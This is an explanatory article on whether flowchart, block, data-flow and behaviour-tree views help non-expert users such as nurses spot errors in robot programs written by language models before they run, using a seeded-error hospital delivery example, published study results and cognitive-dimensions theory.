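# Do flowchart views help non-experts catch errors in AI-written robot code before it runs?

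## What is a person asked to do when they review a robot program as a flowchart?

A flowchart view shows a program's steps and decisions as boxes joined by arrows, either beside the code or in place of it. Some tools for programming robots now offer this view to people who cannot read code. The person describes a task in ordinary language, and a large language model, an AI system trained on text, writes the code. Before the robot moves, the person looks over the flowchart and either approves it or sends it back.

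The *reviewer* is whoever must approve or reject the program before it runs. In these tools the reviewer is usually a *non-expert user*, someone who knows the task the robot should do but has no training in programming or robotics. For example, a nurse who wants medicine carried to a patient knows which room it should go to and what should happen if nobody is there, but may never have seen any code.

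### From a spoken request to robot code

The language model usually writes a short program rather than driving the motors itself. The program calls commands that engineers built beforehand, such as "go to this place" or "say this sentence". *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, 2026) describes the common process, in which software transcribes the user's speech and a language model interprets it and produces executable code.

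The model receives the user's request along with a prepared text, the prompt. *Alchemist* (Karli, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its prompt in detail. It told the model to act as a robot programming helper and listed every available function with its inputs and outputs. It also gave the size of each beaker on the bench and one sample request with the code that should answer it. The prompt told the model not to use made-up functions, and the software put "By using the function library you are provided" in front of everything the user typed. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (2023) uses a similar prompt for robots that drive around buildings. The list of commands can be very short. *Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a research tool that draws flowcharts, used five.

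One demonstration in *Robo-Instruct* (2024) starts with a typed request for a robot to wait at a lift, ask whoever arrives whether they have come for the tour, and take them to a conference room. GPT-4 responded in about seven seconds with a program of roughly ten lines. One line starts a loop that looks for a person, pauses for a second and looks again, with no time limit.

A fixed list of commands limits what the robot can do, but a program can still run smoothly with its steps in the wrong order, the wrong conditions attached to them or the wrong values inside the brackets. Karli and colleagues also distinguish errors that break the code from errors that don't. The computer reports a missing software import because it breaks the code, but an unnecessary action comes to light only when the robot does something nobody wanted.

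### Why the approval falls to the user

Berenz and colleagues note that users rarely specify in their requests how far away the robot should stop, where it should look, or which of two competing actions should take priority. The model fills these gaps itself. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, give the example of someone asking a hospital robot to take medication to the patient in room 1201 and to make sure the patient in 1205 gets dinner. Only the person who made the request can settle whether the medication has to come first, because the wording leaves this open and a professional programmer could not work it out from the code.

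Models also make plain mistakes. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (Fares and Herbold, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, on edits to a manufacturer's own robot-arm programs. The model was right about 99% of the time when it only had to change a value, and between 77% and 83% of the time when it had to reverse a whole movement routine. Current models are far stronger, so the percentages are out of date, though the gap between easy and hard edits may well persist. A stronger model will also be better at guessing what the user left unsaid, but it will still have to guess. The International Federation of Robotics' *Position Paper on AI in Robotics* asks that somebody ensure the quality of AI-generated code, but doesn't specify who.

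Cost is another reason the review may fall to the user. Factories have traditionally hired specialists called integrators to set up their robots, and often paid them more than the robot cost, according to *You Can Now Vibe Code A Robot* (Koetsier, 2026). Vendors market the new tools as not needing an integrator, and without one, the user may be the only person left to look at the program.

Code is hard for non-experts to review. One of the five life scientists who tried Karli and colleagues' system said, "I lack the confidence to examine the code". Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHRIMP* that complex robot plans can stay hard to interpret and verify even when the model writes them out or explains them in plain text. A flowchart view is one attempt to give non-experts something they can read.

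It is harder to establish who uses these tools in practice. The robot maker Standard Bots sells front-line factory workers a drag-and-drop program editor with an AI agent that writes, edits and debugs robot routines. Its sales page promises "No code or expert training required". According to Machine Design's *Standard Bots Pitches Automation Playbook at Automate 2026* (2026), the company showed the agent at a Chicago trade fair in June 2026 and said that about 6% of US manufacturers use robots. Research tools are meant for a wider public. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) lists IT specialists, laboratory technicians and healthcare professionals as users, and *Robo-Blocks* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at novices who want to program social robots. These are all intended users, and a sales page is weak evidence of what happens on a factory floor.

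Hospitals lag behind the research. Moxi, a commercial robot that fetches and delivers items for nurses, could not take instructions in ordinary language in mid-2025, according to *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025). The review *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025) describes models that turn a request to bring surgical tools to an operating room into a sequence of grabbing, going and handing over. A medicine delivery is therefore a realistic example, though not yet routine.

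### One small program as code and in four visual forms

Suppose a nurse tells the robot: "When somebody asks for a delivery, go to the pharmacy and ask whether the medicine is loaded. Then take it to Room 3. If there is a person there, say it has arrived. If not, bring it back." A correct program might look like this in code.

```
wait_for_request()
go_to("Pharmacy")
if ask("Is the medicine loaded?", wait_seconds=120) == "yes":
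    go_to("Room 3")
    if person_detected():
        say("Your medicine is here.")
    else:
        go_to("Pharmacy")
```

The model added the 120-second limit, which the nurse never mentioned. If nobody says yes in time, the program ends and the robot stays at the pharmacy.

A flowchart view shows the program's *control flow*, the order in which the steps run, including branches and loops. Each arrow points to the step that runs next.

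```
[Wait for a request]
         |
         v
[Go to Pharmacy]
         |
         v
<Medicine loaded?> -- no, or no answer in 2 min --> (End)
         |
        yes
         v
[Go to Room 3]
         |
         v
<Check for a person> -- nobody --> [Go to Pharmacy] --> (End)
         |
       person
         v
[Say "Your medicine is here."] --> (End)
```

A *block-based program* shows the same order without arrows. The user snaps labelled pieces together, as in the children's language Scratch or Google's Blockly, and reads them from top to bottom. When one piece sits inside another, the outer piece controls whether the inner one runs.

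```
WHEN a delivery is requested
  GO TO [Pharmacy]
  ASK [Is the medicine loaded?] for at most [2] minutes
  IF answer is [yes]
    GO TO [Room 3]
    IF a person is detected
      SAY [Your medicine is here.]
    ELSE
      GO TO [Pharmacy]
```

A *data-flow graph* has boxes and arrows like a flowchart, but its arrows show where values go rather than which step runs next.

```
question text --> [ask] -- answer --> [is it "yes"?] --> leave or stay
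person sensor -- reading --> [anyone there?] --> announce or go back
"Pharmacy", "Room 3" -- place names --> [go to] --> wheels
```

This drawing doesn't show that the pharmacy comes before Room 3, but it does show where each reading comes from, which the flowchart leaves out. The flow of information in this kind of graph gets harder to follow as the number of wires grows, which is partly why *Node Primitives* (2017), a programming platform for social robots, uses blocks.

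The last visual form, the *behaviour tree*, is a tree of actions and conditions that the robot's software runs directly. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) explains how it runs. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick travels from the root of the tree towards its leaves, and each part it reaches reports success, failure or "still running". A Sequence ticks its children from left to right (top to bottom in the drawing below) and fails as soon as one fails. A Fallback ticks its children in the same order but succeeds as soon as one succeeds.

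```
Sequence
|-- Action: wait for a request
|-- Action: go to Pharmacy
|-- Action: ask "Is the medicine loaded?" (fails without a "yes" in 2 min)
|-- Action: go to Room 3
`-- Fallback
    |-- Sequence
    |   |-- Condition: person detected?
    |   `-- Action: say "Your medicine is here."
    `-- Action: go to Pharmacy
```

If the robot detects nobody, the inner Sequence fails, the Fallback tries its other child, and the robot goes back to the pharmacy. The tree doesn't contain the word "if", so a reader has to know that a Fallback tries its next child when one fails. A reader could also miss that the tree works as intended only if the outer Sequence remembers which children have finished. Without that memory, every tick starts again at the top, and a robot on its way to Room 3 would turn back to the pharmacy.

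### Five ways for the delivery to go wrong

Experimenters who study reviewing often plant faults, called *seeded errors*, so that they know what there is to find. Each of the five below is in a separate copy of the delivery program.

| Error | In the program | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| A | The two branches after the check for a person have changed places | The robot announces the medicine to an empty room, or carries it away from a waiting patient |
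| B | The question at the pharmacy has no time limit, and no step covers silence | Nobody answers and the robot waits for ever |
| C | The destination is Room 8 | The medicine arrives in the wrong room |
| D | The robot keeps up its corridor speed near the bed | It may hit the bed or somebody beside it |
| E | The step labelled "check for a person" uses a reading from the pharmacy | The sensor saw the pharmacist, so the robot greets an empty room |

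Each of these errors could have an ordinary cause. A misheard number would be enough to cause error C, and *GenComUI* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists speech recognition errors among the difficulties of programming a robot by voice. Error B would occur if a nurse did not think of silence and the model did not account for it.

Error D is a *motion-level error*, a fault in the robot's movement that appears only when software computes the path or the robot runs it. Kim and colleagues include collisions and excessive joint speeds in this class, which checks on the code alone cannot catch. In Error E, the label describes what the nurse wanted, but the code does something else. A *faithful view* is a diagram whose steps, branches and values match what the code will do, so a diagram with a box labelled "check for a person" is not faithful if the code uses a stale reading.

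### What has to happen for the review to work

Suppose the nurse reviews the program containing error A as a flowchart on a tablet. The error must be visible in the diagram. The nurse must follow the arrow marked "person" to the box "Go to Pharmacy" and understand that the robot will leave. The nurse must then notice that this differs from their own understanding of the task, and reject the program, even at the end of a long shift and even if the software has been right every other time. If any of these steps fails, this review does not stop the bad run.

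For a given error the chain is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stopped by this route) = P(shown) × P(read correctly, if shown) × P(mismatch noticed, if read correctly) × P(rejected, if noticed)

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the review catches about 66% of bad programs and misses about one in three. The 90% figure is invented, and it is generous. If the diagram doesn't show the error, a reader can't find it there, however careful they are.

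The comparison is hard because people do not have a complete specification in mind. Li and Porfirio imagine the robot meeting the patient in the hallway. A robot that follows its program literally drives on to the room, finds it empty and comes back. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the nurse wants, which the nurse may not have decided until someone asked. Similarly, the nurse must think of an unanswered question before objecting to Error B.

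Studies of program diagrams measure different things that are easily confused. *Preference* is whether people like the diagram or feel that it helps, which researchers measure with questionnaires. The other three measures are steps toward stopping a bad program. *Comprehension* is being able to say correctly what a given program does, so a researcher might ask where the robot goes if Room 3 is empty. *Detection* is finding an error that is there. *Prevention* is keeping the bad program from running. A nurse could like the flowchart, answer every question about it correctly, and still mistakenly approve Room 8 because they never checked the number against the request.

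The *detection rate* is the share of faulty programs, or of faults, that reviewers find. A *false alarm* is a correct program that a reviewer rejects, or a fault reported where there is none. If a reviewer sees 20 faulty programs and 20 correct ones, and rejects 15 of the faulty and 4 of the correct, the detection rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 20%. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every program scores 100% for detection.

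A study's detection rate also depends on whether it counts programs or errors. Suppose one copy of the delivery program contains all five errors, and the nurse notices only the wrong room number, Room 8, and sends the program back. The detection rate is then 100% by program but 20% by error. The robot has not run the faulty program yet, but if the model corrects only the room number and the nurse approves the new version, the robot will set off with the other four errors.

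## Which errors does the flowchart show?

Whether a flowchart shows an error depends on the error and on how the tool makes the flowchart. Some tools generate it from the code with ordinary software, while others have a language model draw it. With block-based programs and behaviour trees, the robot runs the diagram itself, so there is no separate picture that could be wrong, but these diagrams also leave some things out.

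### Deriving the flowchart from the code

Software that derives a flowchart starts by parsing the code. It splits the text into words and symbols, works out which parts sit inside which others, and stores the result as a syntax tree. In the tree for the correct delivery program, the trip to Room 3 and the check for a person are both inside the "yes" branch of the question at the pharmacy. In *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) convert robot programs from text to a syntax tree, and then to a graph of the control flow.

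The software then groups the steps that always run together. A group ends where the program can branch, and a new one starts at any step an arrow can lead to. The delivery program has four groups.

| Group | Steps | What runs next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait for a request, go to the pharmacy, ask whether the medicine is loaded | Group 2 after a "yes", otherwise the end |
| 2 | Go to Room 3, check for a person | Group 3 if there is a person, otherwise group 4 |
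| 3 | Say "Your medicine is here." | The end |
| 4 | Go to the pharmacy | The end |

The arrows come from the last column. Every `if` produces two arrows, and a loop produces one back to the test that determines whether the loop repeats. The delivery program has six arrows and three possible routes, which end with the robot at the pharmacy without a "yes", in Room 3 with a patient, or back at the pharmacy with the medicine undelivered.

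Finally, the software turns the groups into readable boxes. It may give each step in a group its own box or combine several steps into one, and it may replace `person_detected()` with "Check for a person".

The flowchart's boxes and arrows reliably show the program's control flow. In *AI Chain on Large Language Model for Unsupervised Control Flow Graph Generation* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), master's students drew the control flow of 240 error-free Java programs by hand, and two conventional tools reproduced every box and arrow.

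But the arrows cover only the code given to the software. The command `go_to` is itself a program, probably with its own branches for a blocked corridor or a closed door, but the flowchart shows it as one box. If the robot cannot reach Room 3, the command may fail and stop the delivery, and flowcharts of this kind usually have no arrow for that failure.

A flowchart's labels are less dependable than its arrows. In the first flowchart of the delivery program, one arrow had the label "no, or no answer in 2 min". A parser could not have written that, because the code only separates "yes" from everything else, so someone who knew how `ask` handles silence had to add it. A shorter label such as "Medicine loaded?" omits the two-minute limit, and readers learn of it only if the tool shows it when they open the box.

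Some tools use a language model only for the labels. *Flow2Code* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of flowcharts in which an off-the-shelf tool drew the boxes and arrows and GPT-4o reworded each box in plain English. A second model, Gemini 2.0, checked the wording and returned bad labels for rewording up to five times, and people reviewed what was left. Graduate programmers scored samples of the collection, and about 94% passed. That figure also covers flowcharts with the original code in the boxes, so it isn't the pass rate for the plain-English labels alone.

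An illustration in *Flow2Code* shows how rewording a flowchart label in plain English can introduce an error. GPT-4o changed the decision "b ?" to "check if 'b' is equal to zero", but in Python the original test succeeds when b is *not* zero. If the parser's arrows keep their "yes" and "no" labels, readers of the reworded flowchart will follow the wrong branch.

Merging steps also loses information. Toi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Program Flowcharts on Code Generation Using Multimodal LLMs*, gave GPT-4o programming-contest problems together with flowcharts of correct solutions, and hid the nested steps to different depths. The model solved 75% of the problems with the text alone and 85% with the full flowchart. It solved 72% with only the outermost steps showing, 75% with one more level, and 83% with two more. Nearly all the useful information was in the nested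 steps. The percentages come from a language model writing code, so they don't carry over to nurses looking for faults, but the hidden information is missing for both. If a tool cut the delivery program down to its outermost steps, the reader would see the robot wait, go to the pharmacy, and then do "the rest of the delivery".

When a user edits a derived flowchart, the software has to change the code behind it. Changing a room number is easy if the software records which line each box came from. Redrawing an arrow is harder because it may require rearranging nested steps, and some arrows a user could draw, such as one into the middle of a loop, have no direct equivalent in Python.

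### Having a language model draw it

In Cocobo, GPT-4 writes the robot program and then describes it in Mermaid, a simple text language for diagrams. A script converts the description into the format used to display the flowchart. Ge and colleagues chose Mermaid because the display format is long and full of irrelevant detail, which made GPT-4's output less stable. Part of the delivery program might look like this in Mermaid.

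```
A[Go to Room 3] --> B{Is somebody there?}
B -- yes --> C[Say the medicine has arrived]
B -- no --> D[Go back to the pharmacy]
```

A script can draw a flowchart from any correctly formed text, so if the model swaps "yes" and "no", the flowchart looks just as tidy. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt for drawing flowcharts in Mermaid with the instruction "Do not reinterpret or alter the code logic". Such an instruction probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the flowchart matches the code.

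The measured error rates come from outside robotics. Huang and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on the same 240 error-free Java programs. Codex got 75% of the boxes and 65% of the arrows right when they simply asked for the control flow, and 93% and 82% when they split the job into small steps. These results are dated because Codex is several generations old.

*LLMCFG-TGen* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested much newer models on a related task. The models read 60 written descriptions of how a user and a system interact, and drew the control flow. Three doctoral students had drawn reference versions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 94% for boxes and 82% for arrows on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and invented items. The weakest of the four models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 87% and 72%. It did noticeably worse on one set of descriptions, mainly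 because it left out or misplaced a few arrows, which changed the routes through the diagram.

The 18% error rate for arrows can't be assumed to hold when a model draws a robot program. Code spells out every step, whereas a written description leaves some of them open, so code should be easier to draw. An arrow also counted as correct only if the boxes at both ends matched the reference, so one unusually worded box could make several good arrows count as wrong. But the scoring could also be too generous, because the software accepted any box whose meaning was similar enough to the reference. It might well have accepted "Go to Room 8" for "Go to Room 3". For GPT-5.4, the number of routes through the diagram differed from the reference in only about 2.5% of cases, but counting routes can't reveal swapped branches. Error A leaves the delivery program with three routes, the same number as before.

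No measured error rate for model-drawn flowcharts of robot programs has come to light. Ge and colleagues do not report one for Cocobo.

The model may draw what the code was supposed to do instead of what it does. Huang and colleagues also prepared 240 Java programs with small mistakes that change the program's behaviour without stopping it. In one, a stray semicolon makes a loop run ten times without doing anything, and the step that should have been inside it runs once afterwards. The reference drawings showed the loop as the programmer had meant it. The two conventional tools drew what the programs really did, so they were scored as getting only 73% and 70% of the arrows right. The language model scored 80%.

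The researchers counted this as a success, which it is for someone who wants to know what a programmer intended, but it is a serious failure for someone reviewing the code. If the code contains error A, with the branches swapped, and the model has also read the nurse's request, it may draw the branches the right way round. The nurse then sees a correct flowchart and approves a faulty program, and checking the flowchart more carefully would not help. The model can also draw an error that the code does not contain, leading the nurse to reject a good program.

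Cocobo also uses GPT-4 to update the program from a user's edits to the flowchart. The user can add a box, move an arrow or rewrite a step's description, then press a button to apply the changes. The descriptions are ordinary sentences rather than the program's actual settings, so even changing a room number goes through GPT-4.

Models also make errors when they write code from flowcharts. In a study by He and colleagues, 13 models wrote programs from pictures of flowcharts, and the programs were run to check them. The best model, Gemini 2.0, wrote a correct program at the first attempt about 80% of the time when the boxes contained code, and GPT-4o did so about 75% of the time. Across all the models, pass rates were lowest for flowcharts with plain-language boxes, which is a problem for tools aimed at non-experts. These are old models, and they worked from images. *Code-Vision* (2025) found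 that open-source models wrote better code from Mermaid text than from a picture of the same flowchart, so a tool that passes text to the model should do better than these pass rates.

When a model regenerates the program after a correction, it can also change steps the user didn't edit. A nurse who corrects Room 8 to Room 3 should therefore, in principle, review the whole flowchart again. If the same model also draws the new flowchart, the second review has the same weakness as the first.

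### Running the diagram itself

With blocks or a behaviour tree, the robot always runs the steps in the order the diagram shows. Moving a block changes the program directly, without a language model translating the edit. If the model swaps two branches while writing a block-based program, the diagram shows them swapped.

Software can also check such a diagram before anybody sees it. In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) had small open models write behaviour trees for groups of robots and sorted the unusable answers into four types. Some answers were not in XML, the text format that stores the tree, and others were broken XML. Some trees lacked required parts, and some used actions the robots did not have. Majeed and Majid point out that a tree can look plausible to a reader and still not run. Such failures are fairly harmless because the software refuses the tree and the robot stays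 where it is.

Labels are still a problem because a box in a behaviour tree shows a name, not the code that runs. A condition called "Person detected?" may not take a fresh sensor reading. Boxes can also share values through a store called a blackboard, and the lines of the tree don't show what wrote a value or when. A condition that reads an old value from the blackboard looks the same as one that checks the sensor.

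The size of a behaviour tree also affects which errors a reader can see. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *BTGenBot-2*, assembled 5,204 behaviour trees. The trees had about 11 boxes on average, but the largest had 157. No tablet can show 157 readable boxes at once, so the tool has to collapse parts of the tree or make the reader scroll. Collapsed parts hide their contents, just as merged boxes do in a flowchart.

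Blocks usually show their values in slots, so a room number is visible, but some behaviour-tree editors show only an action's name until the reader opens the action.

### Errors that language models make in robot code

How much these gaps matter depends on which errors the models make. The most detailed early answer comes from RoboEval, a set of 16 test tasks for service robots in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*. Each task was worded in five ways, and five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Code Llama and StarCoder) each wrote 50 programs for every wording. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates below describe older models.

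RoboEval checks the robot's actions as well as its final answer. A simple simulator holds lists of rooms, objects and people, and the replies those people will give. It runs each program in several versions of the building and records every action. A second piece of software compares that record with rules about what has to happen and in what order. For example, a robot that has to count the conference rooms without markers must visit every conference room before it reports a number, so a program that guesses fails even if its number is correct.

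The researchers sorted the failures into three categories. In a *Python error*, the code itself breaks. The GPT models' Python errors came mostly from undefined variables, while StarCoder's programs often got stuck in loops. In a *robot execution error*, the program tells the robot to do something impossible, such as picking up an object while already holding one. Invented places and objects caused 34% of these errors for GPT-3.5, 68% for PaLM 2, 73% for Code Llama and 81% for StarCoder.

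In a *task-completion error*, the program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. In most of these errors, the robot either failed to say something in the right place or got the first or last action wrong. These two types made up all of GPT-4's task-completion errors, 96% of GPT-3.5's, and 67% to 80% of those from the other three models.

Many of these failures came from the phrase "Come back and tell me". The robot can return only if the program first saves its starting position, and the models often left that step out. Some then invented a destination. In a task about a grilled cheese sandwich, the program sent the robot back to a kitchen that the request never mentioned. A faithful flowchart would show a "Go to the kitchen" box, which the person who made the request would have a good chance of noticing, but if the program left out the return trip, there would be no odd box to notice.

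Small changes in wording also affected the models' programs. Replacing "ask" with "inquire" seemed to stop some models from using the robot's `ask` command. GPT-4 never produced a correct program for one of the 80 wordings, and StarCoder never did for 39 of them.

The researchers also had each model write a new program whenever its old one crashed or commanded an impossible action in the simulator, and all five models improved. Someone else still has to find the task-completion errors, because programs with those errors can run without triggering either failure.

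Chen and Huang (2023), in *Forgetful Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Bard and LLaMA 2 write programs for a robot arm to pick up a 25 ml measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put the cylinder back. Each model tried ten times, and none of the 30 programs worked.

Twenty-nine of the 30 programs contained what Chen and Huang call a factual error: the models used made-up container sizes instead of the ones in the prompt. Twenty-eight programs also contained a physical error, an action that spoils the task even when the rest of the code is sound. In one example, the program poured correctly, then moved the cylinder down over the beaker and opened the gripper. A flowchart would show that extra step as a box, but it would reveal a made-up beaker height only if it displayed the numbers.

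Telling the models to treat everything in the prompt as fact did not solve the problem. Giving them a command that looked up the dimensions and repeating the important constraints next to the request helped more. ChatGPT then completed 6 of 10 attempts and LLaMA 2 completed 4. For Bard, the text gives a success rate of 70%, but the results table lists eight successes.

Later models do better, but the hard cases were still difficult for them in the most recent of these tests. Izzo and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, write behaviour trees for 52 simulated tasks, giving each model the task and a list of the actions the robot could perform.

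| | GPT-5 (Thinking mode) | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks completed | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium tasks completed | 15 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Hard tasks completed | 5 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Trees using only the listed actions | 92% | 90% |
| Trees in valid XML | 87% | 83% |
| Trees whose logic matched the request | 87% | 81% |

With one worked example in the prompt, the results on hard tasks rose to 9 and 8 out of 16. Software can reject an invented action or broken XML without human help, so the last row of the table matters more for a reviewer. Three experts judged whether each tree's structure did what the task description asked, and found a mismatch in 13% of GPT-5's trees and 19% of Claude's. The hard tasks emphasize fault recovery, unfamiliar actions and more complex reasoning. Fault recovery is largely a matter of branches, which flowcharts are supposed to make clear.

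Other recent tests used weaker models. Nie and colleagues ran programs written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a real household robot. Without any checks, 6 of 15 tasks ran without a failure, and 14 did when an automatic checker could send errors back to the model. A failure here means only that something broke or collided, so a run in which the robot fetched the wrong bottle might still count as a success. Majeed and Majid found that a small open model with extra training wrote a usable tree 72% of the time without an example and 98% of the time with two.

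Models from late 2026 are stronger than any of these and probably make fewer errors on the same tasks, but they still have to guess whatever a request doesn't specify.

### Six classes of error

Sorting errors by how they would look in a diagram is more useful to a reviewer than sorting them by how the computer reacts to them.

| Class | Example from the studies | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order or branch | The robot sets off before its mapping software is ready (Nie and colleagues) | A |
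| Missing case | The program has no return trip after "come back and tell me" (*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*) | B |
| Wrong value | The program contains made-up sizes for the containers (Chen and Huang) | C |
| Misleading label | "Equal to zero" describes a test that succeeds when the value is not zero (He and colleagues) | E |
| Wrong assumption about the world | Something has moved and blocked the destination (Nie and colleagues) | None |
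| Motion-level error | The robot drives forward 3 metres with less than 2 metres free (Nie and colleagues) | D |

Some errors could fit more than one class. A blocked destination is a wrong assumption if the path was clear when the model wrote the program, and a wrong value if the destination was never reachable. Extra steps, such as letting go of the cylinder over the beaker, fit best under wrong order.

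Misleading labels can also come from the code itself. When Fares and Herbold asked a model to reverse a robot arm's routine, it had to rewrite the title and the comments as well as the movements. If a model reverses the movements but keeps the old title, a flowchart box that uses the title will show the opposite direction from the one the arm takes. Error E could arise in a similar way.

```
person_in_room = person_detected()
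go_to("Room 3")
if person_in_room:
    say("Your medicine is here.")
```

The name `person_in_room` is reassuring, but the robot takes the reading while it is still at the pharmacy.

### Where the five planted errors appear

Whether an error is visible depends on the details of the tool, so the comparison below uses these assumptions. The derived flowchart shows each command with its main value, such as a room. Other settings are hidden inside the box, and steps in which the robot neither moves nor speaks are merged into the box before them. The model-drawn flowchart resembles Cocobo's, where opening a box shows a written description instead of the settings. Blocks show their values in slots, while the behaviour tree hides them inside its boxes.

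| Planted error | Derived from the code | Drawn by a language model | Run by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: swapped branches | Visible | Visible if the model copies the code, absent if it draws what the nurse meant | Visible |
| B: no time limit for an answer | Visible on opening the box, as a blank setting | Absent | Blocks: visible as an empty slot. Tree: visible on opening the box |
| C: Room 8 instead of Room 3 | Visible | Visible if the model copies the number, absent if it writes "the patient's room" | Blocks: visible. Tree: visible on opening the box |
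| D: corridor speed near the bed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| E: old reading from the pharmacy | Visible on opening the box | Absent if the model trusts the name in the code | Blocks: visible from the order of the steps. Tree: visible on opening the box |

Some of the errors listed as visible are hard to spot. For error B, the reader sees a blank where a time limit could be and has to know that a blank means waiting forever. Apart from that blank, the only sign is a missing arrow. A flowchart drawn by a model can hide the error by adding a sensible "no answer" arrow that the code does not have.

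Error E is hard to see even with the box open. The derived flowchart shows the name of a stored value where the reader might expect a new check, and someone who has never programmed may not notice the difference. If the fault is inside the ready-made `person_detected` command, none of the diagrams shows it.

Error D never appears in the flowchart because the delivery program doesn't set a speed. The command `go_to` leaves that to the navigation software. Even if the program did set one, a nurse could not tell from a box reading "0.8 metres per second" whether the robot can stop before it reaches the bed. Tools such as RoboCritics therefore examine the computed movement instead of the program.

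Wrong assumptions about the world are just as hard to see. The program, and therefore any diagram of it, is the same whether the door to Room 3 is open or shut.

A flowchart is best suited to revealing errors A and C, but a model-drawn flowchart is the least certain to show them. A tool could reduce that uncertainty by using parsing software to draw the boxes and arrows and copy every place and number straight from the code. The language model would only reword the rest of each label, much as in *Flow2Code*. The model could then no longer correct a swapped branch in the flowchart while leaving it wrong in the program, but it could still give a box the wrong name.

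## What does theory predict about reading a program as a diagram?

A flowchart that matches the code shows swapped branches and wrong room numbers, but the nurse still has to notice them. How easily she can do so depends partly on how the flowchart arranges its information. Psychologists have compared ways of writing programs since the 1970s. Their work helped produce a vocabulary called the *cognitive dimensions*, which describes how a notation helps or hinders particular mental tasks.

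Green (1989), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Notations*, argued that every notation makes some information easy to find and obscures the rest, so a notation can only be good for particular tasks. Green and Petre (1996) applied this idea to visual programming languages. *Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts* (Green and Blackwell, 1998) is a tutorial that presents the idea to designers as about 13 dimensions, seven of which are relevant to reviewing a program. The definitions below draw on this tutorial and on *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, a research review by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues.

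| Dimension | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Visibility | How easily a reader can see the parts of a program and put two of them side by side |
| Hidden dependencies | Links between parts that the notation doesn't show, or shows from one end only |
| Hard mental operations | Steps so taxing that readers resort to their fingers or a pencil to keep track |
| Closeness of mapping | How closely the notation resembles the thing it describes |
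| Secondary notation | Extra meaning that layout, colour, grouping or notes add to the official symbols |
| Diffuseness | How many symbols, or how much space, the notation needs to express something |
| Error-proneness | Whether the notation invites careless mistakes and makes them hard to find |

The dimensions apply to a notation together with the equipment people use it on. Green's example is a system for dictating Pascal programs. The speech recognition worked reasonably well, but the program had to be grammatically correct at every moment, and hardly anyone can dictate Pascal from start to finish without leaving something out. A flowchart on a large sheet of paper likewise has better visibility than the same flowchart on a phone.

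### The delivery program in seven boxes

The flowchart of the delivery program does well on most of these dimensions. All seven boxes fit on one screen. The flowchart is more diffuse than the code, using seven boxes, three end points and nine arrows to show eight lines of code, but at this size the extra symbols add little reading effort. It requires few hard mental operations because no route passes through more than two questions.

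Closeness of mapping is fairly good, since "Go to Room 3" is something a nurse might say. But the pharmacy appears as two boxes in the flowchart even though it is one place, and the arrow lengths don't reflect corridor lengths. A floor plan showing the robot's route would match the hospital more closely. In *Block-based or graph-based?*, Ritschel, Holmes and colleagues (2025) point out that drawing locations or movement paths would greatly reduce the effort of picturing what a list of robot commands does.

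A flowchart shows some hidden dependencies but not others. In older programming languages, a line might tell the computer to jump to line 6, while nothing at line 6 shows where the jump came from. Green and Blackwell note that a flowchart's arrow shows the jump from both ends. The nurse can follow the arrow from "Go to Room 3" back to the question at the pharmacy. But the arrows don't show where values come from, so the old sensor reading in error E is still a hidden dependency.

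Error-proneness matters to a reviewer mainly because some mistakes are hard to see. "Room 8" looks much like "Room 3". The labels on the two arrows leaving a decision are small, and swapping them changes which path the robot takes without moving any of the boxes.

### The same kind of flowchart with fifty boxes

Suppose the hospital adds steps for lifts, closed doors, a low battery and several more rooms, until the flowchart has fifty boxes. If a tablet shows twelve readable boxes at a time, the program fills at least five screens. A nurse who wants to check that Room 3 and Room 12 both have a step for an absent patient may have to remember one branch while looking at the other. Green and Blackwell argue that people need to see similar items side by side to judge whether they are treated consistently.

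The number of routes can grow much faster than the number of boxes. The delivery program has three routes, but ten yes-or-no questions in a row, with the branches rejoining after each, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Nobody will trace them all, so the reader has to think in larger units, such as "this part repeats until somebody answers". Green regarded the ordinary flowchart as poor at showing such units, because the reader has to work out from each arrangement of boxes and arrows whether it is a loop or a choice. In code or blocks, a word such as "repeat" or "if" shows which it is.

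Long runs of questions also create hard mental operations. Green mentions an earlier argument that some conditional programs are difficult because the reader has to keep track of a growing number of implied negatives. If a box comes after four "no" answers, the robot reaches it only when four separate conditions are all false, and the box doesn't list them.

Hidden dependencies also become harder to trace. According to Green and Blackwell, the difficulty of finding one depends on the length of the trail, the number of branches along it and the effort of following each link. A sensor reading that the program stored thirty boxes earlier could be hard to trace for all three reasons. Spreadsheets have a similar weakness, since a formula shows which cells it uses but not which other cells use its result. Green cites a study in which experienced spreadsheet users spent 42% of their time moving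 the cursor, mainly to inspect other cells. Green and Blackwell write that people are tempted to guess and hope when the trails get long.

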